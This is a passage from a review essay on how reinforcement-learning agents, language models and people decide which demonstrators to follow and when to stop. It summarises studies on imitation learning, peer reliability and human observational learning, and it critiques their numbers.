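where γ is the discount factor, the weight that each step gets relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a goal distance of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 20. At a distance of 1 the bound is 200, which is the largest loss possible, so it guarantees nothing. Only the nearest goal counts, which means that adding demonstrators with distant goals doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as the learner can predict where their behaviour leads. But the proof assumes that each demonstrator is optimal for its own goal, which a random one isn't.

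### Surpassing a mediocre expert

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, have an explicit rule for how much to rely on an expert. Their learner has recordings of the states that experts passed through, but not of their actions or rewards. It guesses each missing action by finding the most similar change of state in its own experience. Each update then combines a lesson from the expert with one from the learner's own experience. The expert's share is

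min(A × B, C)

- A compares the learner's current value estimates for the expert's action and its own. It is 0.5 if they are equal, close to 1 if the expert's looks much better and close to 0 if the learner's does.
- B measures how often the learner has trained on similar states. It equals ln(1 + n)/ln(1 + n_max), where n is the number of updates so far, up to a limit of n_max.
- C is lower when the learner's guess about the expert's action is less reliable.

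With n_max at 150,000, B is already 0.58 after 1,000 updates. If the two actions look equally good and the guess is reliable, the expert's share is then 0.29. The share falls towards zero once the learner's own actions look better.

Tests of the method used five simplified Atari games, with ten runs of 5 million steps each. The experts were agents whose training had stopped at a mediocre level. In four games, the learner's final score was 24% to 130% higher than the same algorithm's score without experts. The fifth game, Freeway, showed no gain because it was easy to learn alone. In Space Invaders, the learner scored 186 while the experts scored 95. Three other imitation methods didn't surpass the experts in the three games used for that comparison.

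In Space Invaders, the expert's share rose for 1.5 million steps, stayed level for another million and then fell almost to zero. This is good evidence that a learner can use a mediocre expert and then stop following it. Increasing the number of recorded state changes from 15,000 to 30,000 raised the score from 115 to 170, but increasing it to 100,000 raised the score only to 186.

However, all the experts shared the learner's goal, and none was random or hostile. A hostile expert could be a serious problem because the recordings contain no rewards, so the learner uses the reward from its own action when it learns from the expert's. A bad action could therefore get credit for a reward that a different action produced. The learner would have to try the bad action itself to correct this.

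### What remains after the expert leaves

A learner may have to act without a demonstrator before it has decided to stop following one. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, using a 10 × 10 grid with walls and four possible reward sites, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75. Learners spent ten episodes with a well-trained expert and then ten without it. They ran 1,000 simulations of each experiment.

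The study compared two ways of using the expert. Policy copiers mixed their own choices with moves towards the expert's position. Value shapers added a bonus to their estimated value of any action they saw the expert take. Each type had a model-free version, which learned only the values of actions, and a model-based version, which also learned where each move led and used this to practise on simulated moves.

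| Learner | With the expert | After the expert left |
|---|---|---|
| Value shaper, either version | Matched the expert | Kept its performance |
| Policy copier, model-free | Beat the best solo learner | Fell below the model-free solo learner |
| Policy copier, model-based | Beat the best solo learner | Kept improving and overtook the value shapers |

The model-free copier had followed the expert along a few routes and had learned little about the rest of the grid. The model-based copier could use its map to plan new routes.

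In a second experiment, the researchers swapped two of the rewards when they removed the expert, which made some of its past advice wrong. Nearly all learners did worse at first, including the value shapers, whose bonuses still favoured the old choices, but the model-based learners recovered.

None of these learners decided when to stop relying on the expert. The weight on its advice stayed fixed until the experimenters removed it. The copier's collapse may also be partly due to tuning, since the experimenters tuned the social learners' settings only on the ten episodes with the expert, but the solo learners' settings on all twenty. When they also tuned the social learners' learning rates, the best rates were so low that the learners learned little from their own experience. Solo learning seems unnecessary when a reliable expert is present, as it did for the agent that Ndousse and colleagues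 always trained with experts.

Only a good expert was available in these simulations. The value shaper's bonus doesn't depend on whether the advice works, so it would initially give an opponent's actions the same boost.

### Language models with unreliable peers

Experiments on language models have controlled the reliability of peers more directly. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models two peers, one always right and one always wrong. Each model saw the peers' answers to five earlier questions, without being told which were correct, and then their answers to a new question. The tasks are single questions, so they test whom a model trusts but not how it handles delayed effects.

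The researchers trained small models to answer correctly in this setting. They then ran two further tests, one in which the peers swapped reliability on the new question and one in which both were wrong. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B on maths problems. The same model trained without peers scored 64.9%.

| Peers on the new question | Model sees answers only | Model also sees reasoning |
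|---|---|---|
| Same reliability as before | 73.0% | 86.5% |
| Reliability swapped | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| Both wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% |

If the model had relied on the peers' records, the swap should have caused a large drop in performance. The small drop suggests that it mostly judged the new answers on their merits. This often let it reject a wrong peer's answer when the other peer was right. But when both peers were wrong, the model did much worse than it would have alone. The same was true for both models tested, on both maths and coding.

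The maths scores are all multiples of 1/37, so the test probably had only 37 questions, and the drop from 86.5% to 81.1% would be a difference of two questions. The fall from 73.0% to 5.4% is far too large to be chance. It's unsurprising, because one peer had always been right during training, so the model had no reason to learn to work without them.

Zhou and colleagues got better results by having the model describe each peer's reliability from the history alone before it saw the new question and answers. Even without training, this raised Qwen's accuracy on coding from 50.0% to 75.7% when it saw only the peers' answers. A description of the peers helps a model choose between them, but it isn't enough to determine when the model should trust its own answer instead.

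Language models can also fail by choosing a peer too soon. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated work to one of two peers in each round, over 30 runs of 50 rounds. They usually settled on one peer within a few rounds and stayed with it, even though it was the worse one in many runs. UCB tried both peers and then mostly used the better one.

Agents can copy often without copying selectively. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) found that language-model agents copied 77% of the time and people 54% when groups searched a map for the best location. The agents that copied more earned only slightly more, with a correlation of 0.25. Even useful peers may only reduce the number of tokens needed for learning. When Jha and colleagues let agents copy one another's written instructions, GPT-OSS-120B used a third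 fewer tokens while learning, but it did not clearly outperform independent learners that used the same number of tokens.

### Which bandit results carry over

There is good evidence that selective following works in tasks with many steps when demonstrators are helpful, less when they are useless, and almost none when they are hostile. Mirzaei and colleagues have not reported results for the free-energy method on such tasks.

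| Result in bandits | Evidence from tasks with many steps |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrators speed up learning | Shown with several methods |
| A learner can surpass a mediocre demonstrator | Shown when both have the same goal |
| A learner can ignore a useless demonstrator | Shown with parked cars, in three runs |
| Random demonstrators do little harm | Shown in a maze, after training with a cue to others' success |
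| A learner can quickly drop an opponent | Expected only if rewards come often |
| A learner can find one good agent among many opponents | Not tested |
| A consistent second-best demonstrator can trap a learner | Expected, and probably worse |

A learner should be able to stop following an opponent easily if the opponent's actions soon lead to penalties. If rewards are rare, following the opponent and exploring alone both earn nothing for a long time, so the learner has little evidence for preferring one to the other. The opponent may also lead the learner into states from which the learner can't recover.

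The second-best trap could be worse in tasks with many steps, because a better plan may differ from the demonstrator's at several of them. The learner that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis tested on Atari games eventually chose a random action 1% of the time. With six actions available, it would try any particular one at random about once in 600 visits to a state. If a better plan needed three particular actions in a row, and none helped without the others, random exploration would produce all three about once in 216 million attempts.

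## How do people choose whom to watch and when to stop?

Most bandit algorithms for social learners automatically receive every demonstrator's action on every trial. For people, watching takes time and attention, so they also have to decide whether it is worthwhile. Psychologists have studied this decision, and the choice of whom to watch, with games in which the experimenters control the demonstrators' skill or goals.

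### When watching is worth its cost

In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), people played a treasure hunt on a 12 × 11 grid. Each player had to reach a particular chest, and a coloured barrier could block the way. To pass it, the player needed an amulet from a wizard of the same colour, but only one of those wizards had it. A computer-controlled expert knew which one and was heading to its own chest. On each turn, the player could watch the expert take one step for 1 point or take a step alone for 3. Asking a wizard for the amulet cost 5 points. Unspent points increased players' pay.

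The experts did not learn, since each walked the best route to its own goal whatever happened. Watching them could still be useless to the player. For example, an expert with no barrier in front of its chest had no reason to visit a wizard.

Ying and colleagues compared the players with a model that weighs two costs on every turn. The first is the cost of acting alone, which means visiting the possible wizards and then walking to the chest. The second is the expected cost of watching:

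average over the expert's possible goals and beliefs of (cost of the watching needed + cost of acting afterwards)

If watching is the better option, the learner in the model watches the expert take one step, updates the probability of each goal and belief with Bayes' rule, and compares the two options again. The learner assumes the expert usually takes an efficient route, so a step towards one wizard raises the probability that this wizard has the amulet.

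Suppose two wizards stand on opposite sides of the player, each four steps from the player and six from the chest, and the expert is certain to reveal the right one. A player who guesses correctly loses 35 points: 12 to reach the wizard, 5 to ask and 18 to reach the chest. A player who guesses wrong loses another 29 points by walking eight steps to the other wizard and asking again. Guessing therefore loses 14.5 more points on average than knowing the right wizard, so watching is worthwhile if the expert reveals the answer within 14 steps. If the wizards stand two steps apart, a wrong guess adds 11 points to the loss, and watching is worthwhile for at most five steps.

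The published formula for acting alone counts the steps needed to visit every remaining wizard, as if the right one always came last. With the wizards on opposite sides, this would justify watching for up to 28 steps instead of 14. If the program uses the same formula, the model watches in some cases where a player who minimised the average number of steps would act alone.

The researchers recruited 321 people for four experiments and excluded those with unusually low scores, leaving 298 for analysis. Each person played ten maps.

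| Experiment | Agents the player could watch | Chests | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One expert | 1 | 53 |
| 2 | One expert | 3 | 94 |
| 3 | Two experts | 3 | 78 |
| 4 | One expert and one novice | 3 | 73 |

The model accurately predicted how many steps people watched. Across all four experiments, the agreement between its predictions and people's behavior was 0.89, on a scale where 1 means that every prediction is exactly right. Three simpler models, which ignored the experts' goals, costs, or both, scored at most 0.21.

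This is strong evidence, because the researchers set the model's parameters in advance instead of fitting them to the players. But the three rival models were versions of it with parts removed. A good rule of thumb, such as watching until the expert turns towards a wizard, might have come closer to the players' behavior. All four models also did well at predicting the total points spent, so the case for the full model rests on the data about how long people watched.

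*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, shows that whether and how long people watched depended on the details of the map. On one map, players watched for 2.9 steps on average. When the researchers added two more wizards, so that the expert's first turn revealed less, players watched for 7 steps. When players needed a red amulet and the expert's route could reveal only who had the blue one, most didn't watch at all.

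### Why people sometimes watched the novice

In the fourth experiment, people could watch either an expert or a novice, and knew which was which. The novice didn't know who had the amulet, so it went to the nearest wizard, then the next, until it found the right one. The game no longer showed whether a wizard had handed over an amulet, so players had to work this out from what an agent did next.

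After a novice asks a wizard, its next move shows whether that wizard has the amulet. The novice heads for its chest if the wizard has it, and for another wizard if not. With two wizards on the map, this one move is enough to identify which has the amulet. With six, five times out of six it rules out only one wizard.

People preferred to watch the novice when the map had few wizards and the novice was standing near one, but they preferred the expert when the map had many wizards. So they chose the agent whose next moves would be more informative, which wasn't always the more skilled one. The novice was useful because it reacted to its own results, which a non-learner never does.

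In all four experiments, people watched more than the model did. The difference was largest when the model watched only one of two agents, while people sometimes looked at the other too. Ying and colleagues suggest that players may have been unsure how well they understood the agents, or may have been curious. In the earlier study, they suggested that people watched an extra step or two in case the agent's last move had been a mistake.

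The extra watching used few additional points. In the earlier study, players spent an average of 77.4 points per map, and the model spent 76.7. Watching more may also be a sensible habit outside the game, where an agent labelled "expert" may not be one.

### Finding out who is worth copying

The players in the treasure hunt knew who the experts were. In *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable*, Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues (2023) studied groups whose members couldn't see one another's rewards and had to work this out from how the others moved. Larger groups did better on average, by more than simple copying rules predicted. This suggests that people can infer from someone's movements whether that person has found something good, and copy selectively.

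However, everyone in those groups was looking for the same thing. Someone with the opposite goal who had found what they wanted would presumably have looked just as successful.

In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020) used demonstrators that fit the definition of a non-learner exactly. Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which won more often. Between their own choices, they saw choices that they believed another participant was making, but not the results of those choices. A computer made them, picking the better symbol 80% of the time for a skilled demonstrator and 20% of the time for an unskilled one.

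In the first experiment, each of 24 people saw both a skilled and an unskilled demonstrator. They chose correctly 76% of the time with the skilled one and 73% with the unskilled one, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second, each of 44 people saw only one kind. Compared with how they did alone, people with the skilled demonstrator did about 5 percentage points better, and those with the unskilled one did about 4 points worse.

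Najar and colleagues suggest that seeing both kinds of demonstrator protects people from the bad one. But the first experiment was also easier, since the better symbol won 70% of the time instead of 60%. People may have avoided copying the bad demonstrator because their own evidence was clearer.

The researchers then fitted several models to the choices. When people watched the skilled demonstrator, the best model treated each of its choices as a kind of reward:

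new value of the symbol = old value + α × (1 − old value)

With α at 0.1, seeing the demonstrator choose a symbol would raise the symbol's value from 0.5 to 0.55, and the effect would last for several trials. Participants had to repeat the demonstrator's choice before continuing, which might have strengthened this effect. When participants watched the unskilled demonstrator, a model with no social influence fitted best.

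People could tell the two apart without seeing any of the demonstrators' rewards. Najar and colleagues explain this by proposing that people copy a demonstrator more if its choices tend to match what they themselves have found to be good. The free-energy score uses a similar idea, since it is higher for an agent whose choices fit the learner's own beliefs.

Ignoring the unskilled demonstrator was safe but wasted information. With only two symbols, doing the opposite of what that demonstrator did would have helped people as much as copying the skilled one. But people had little reason to try this, because they thought the demonstrator had the same goal as they did, and someone with the same goal may be bad at the task but is unlikely to be reliably wrong.

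### Learning from someone with different tastes

People can learn from a demonstrator they shouldn't copy if they know why its choices differ from theirs. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, tested this with three slot machines that each gave out the same three foods but with different probabilities. Participants first learned the food preferences of two computer-controlled agents, one with tastes similar to their own and one with very different tastes. They then watched each agent choose between pairs of machines, without ever seeing which food came out. On a third of the trials they chose for themselves, and at the end they had to eat what one of their choices had won.

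The 43 people in the analysis picked their own best machine about equally often with either agent. With the dissimilar agent, they picked their worst machine somewhat more often and the middle one less often, so they did slightly worse overall. Copying that agent would have led them to the machines most likely to give food they disliked.

An observer can learn from such an agent in two ways. The simpler way is to rank the machines by how often the agent chooses them, then reverse the ranking. The other is to work out what the machines contain. If an agent that loves crisps keeps choosing one machine, that machine probably gives crisps, and the observer can then decide how much they want crisps.

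The two methods differ most on the middle machine. Reversing the agent's order leaves this machine in the middle for everyone, but someone who infers the contents might want it nearly as much as the best one if they like two of the foods almost equally and can't stand the third. Participants' choices of the middle machine varied a lot, and a model that inferred the contents predicted these choices better than one that reversed the order. The model that inferred the contents also fitted almost every participant better overall.

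Collette and colleagues acknowledge that the settings of their inference model can adjust to differences in people's tastes. The better fit is therefore good evidence that people did more than reverse the agent's choices, but weaker evidence that they made the model's exact calculation. Brain scans taken during the task support inference. Activity in one region at the front of the brain varied with how much the agent would value a machine, even when the observer had opposite tastes. This activity matched the agent's values more closely in people who learned more from the dissimilar agent, with a correlation of 0.39.

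The method in *PsiPhi-Learning* is similar, but Collette and colleagues made the problem easier by teaching people the agents' tastes beforehand. Every participant could recall them correctly. The agents also learned from their own results. Someone who meets an unfamiliar non-learner has not been taught its tastes.

### Explorers or consistent partners?

Researchers have proposed two opposite views of whom people should prefer to watch. One is that people should choose partners who explore, because these partners try many options and an observer who sees the results learns about all the options without taking the losses from bad ones. The other is that people should choose consistent partners, who usually earn more and are easier to copy.

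In *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?*, Morishita, Murawski and colleagues (2025) expected people to prefer explorers. Participants watched two partners play a three-armed bandit for 30 trials each, then chose one of them to watch on a new bandit for 60 trials. The arms gave a reward 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Participants saw their partner's rewards but not their own. They believed the partners were people. Both were copies of the same simple learning program, but one chose much more randomly than the other.

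Most people chose the more consistent partner. In a pilot study, 13 of 20 people preferred it, 5 preferred the explorer and 2 had no preference. The preregistered main study, with 55 people, found the same pattern.

The choice was reasonable for this task. If both programs had learned the true averages, the consistent one would take the best arm 99% of the time and the explorer only 46%. Copying every choice would then earn about 0.75 per trial with the consistent program and 0.56 with the explorer. The explorer's results would also take a long time to become useful. After 60 trials, with about 28 pulls of the best arm and 19 of the middle one, the expected difference between their averages would still be less than twice its standard error.

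People seem to have cared mostly about a partner's success. In Morishita and colleagues' statistical comparison of the possible reasons, a partner's earnings predicted people's choices best. Predictability had about half as much influence, and the amount of information a partner's choices provided had no clear effect. The data can't fully separate earnings from consistency, because the consistent partner also tended to earn more. The review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026) calls for experiments that vary these qualities independently.

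People who preferred consistent partners relied more on copying actions, while those who preferred explorers relied more on the rewards they saw. This difference was partly a response to the partner, since the same people copied less when watching the explorer.

The review describes mixed evidence on how watching others affects people's own exploration. Economic theory predicts that people will leave exploring to others, so groups will explore too little. Some experiments did find that people explored less in groups than alone. But in another experiment, people who watched highly exploratory agents explored more themselves.

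The argument for watching explorers holds only if the observer can see their rewards. If the rewards are hidden, the observer learns nothing about the arms from a partner that picks at random, however many arms it tries. Preferring consistent partners is then a good way to avoid random demonstrators, but it can't protect the observer from an opponent.

In the three-armed bandit above, an optimal demonstrator would earn about 22.5 rewards over 30 trials, a random one 15 and an opponent 7.5. An observer who saw these totals would rank the demonstrators correctly. Without the totals, an observer who preferred consistent demonstrators would rate the opponent as highly as the optimal demonstrator and above the random one, even though copying the opponent earns half as much as copying the random one.

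Consistency was a good sign in the study by Morishita and colleagues because their partners were learners. A learner usually settles on an arm after finding that it pays well, though it can settle too early on the wrong one. A non-learner's consistency is unrelated to its results. Most people in everyday life learn from their results, so preferring consistent people may work well unless they have fixed habits or different goals.

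### Combining observation with experience

People who can see their own rewards have to weigh them against what others do. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024) varied how reliable each source was. On each trial, participants watched another player choose one of two boxes to get a coloured token. The other player knew which colour was valuable, but a box gave its usual colour only 80% or 60% of the time. Participants then chose a token themselves and saw what it paid.

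On average, people shifted towards the more reliable source. They relied less on watching when the boxes had recently been inconsistent. When their own rewards had been inconsistent, they relied less on those and more on the other player. But individuals differed greatly. The researchers fitted five models to each person's choices and grouped people by their best-fitting model.

| Strategy that fitted best | Study 1 (126 people) | Study 2 (493 people) |
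|---|---|---|
| Own rewards only | 17% | 5% |
| Watching only | 32% | 19% |
| Both, with fixed weights | 11% | 33% |
| Both, with weights that follow reliability | 21% | 27% |
| Neither | 20% | 17% |

The group whose weights followed reliability learned fastest but made up only about a quarter of the participants. The exact shares are uncertain because they changed a lot between the two studies and because, across all participants, the models with fixed and changing weights fitted almost equally well. It still seems clear that no single rule describes everybody.

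Participants knew that the other player in this task always knew which token was valuable, so relying only on watching was much safer than it would be with an unknown non-learner.

### Comparing people with the algorithms

The free-energy method treats bad demonstrators similarly to how people did in the study by Najar and colleagues. By its formulas, a free-energy learner with the usual settings, watching the same two demonstrators, would typically follow the skilled one until its own belief in the better symbol reached about 0.76. It would stop following the unskilled one at about 0.59 and, like the participants, would then ignore that demonstrator instead of doing the opposite.

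The free-energy learner gives up no reward to observe others, and it observes every demonstrator on every trial, even long after it has stopped following any of them. If each observation on the reference task reduced its reward by 0.025 units, watching one demonstrator for 2,000 trials would take away 50 units, slightly more than the roughly 47 that a solo learner loses. The learner would then need a rule for when to stop watching, as the players in the treasure hunt did.

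The players occasionally glanced at the less informative agent. Mirzaei and colleagues suggest something similar for their method, a soft choice in which the learner sometimes picks an agent with a slightly worse score. In the treasure hunt, these glances only used up points, because each map was a separate problem and the agents never changed. If the demonstrators' quality changed over time, a learner who kept glancing could discover that a formerly useless agent had become worth following.

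People also appear to apply what they learn from one demonstrator to the next. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,941 people. Participants learned to associate features, such as another person's success, with reward, and they changed how they learned from others according to the rewards they got. The preference method of Karimian and colleagues, by contrast, gives every new demonstrator a starting preference of zero.

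Learning about features helps people judge somebody new sooner, but it could also mislead them. Someone who has often done well by following consistent people would probably trust a consistent opponent from the start, whereas a learner using the preference method would begin with no opinion of that opponent.
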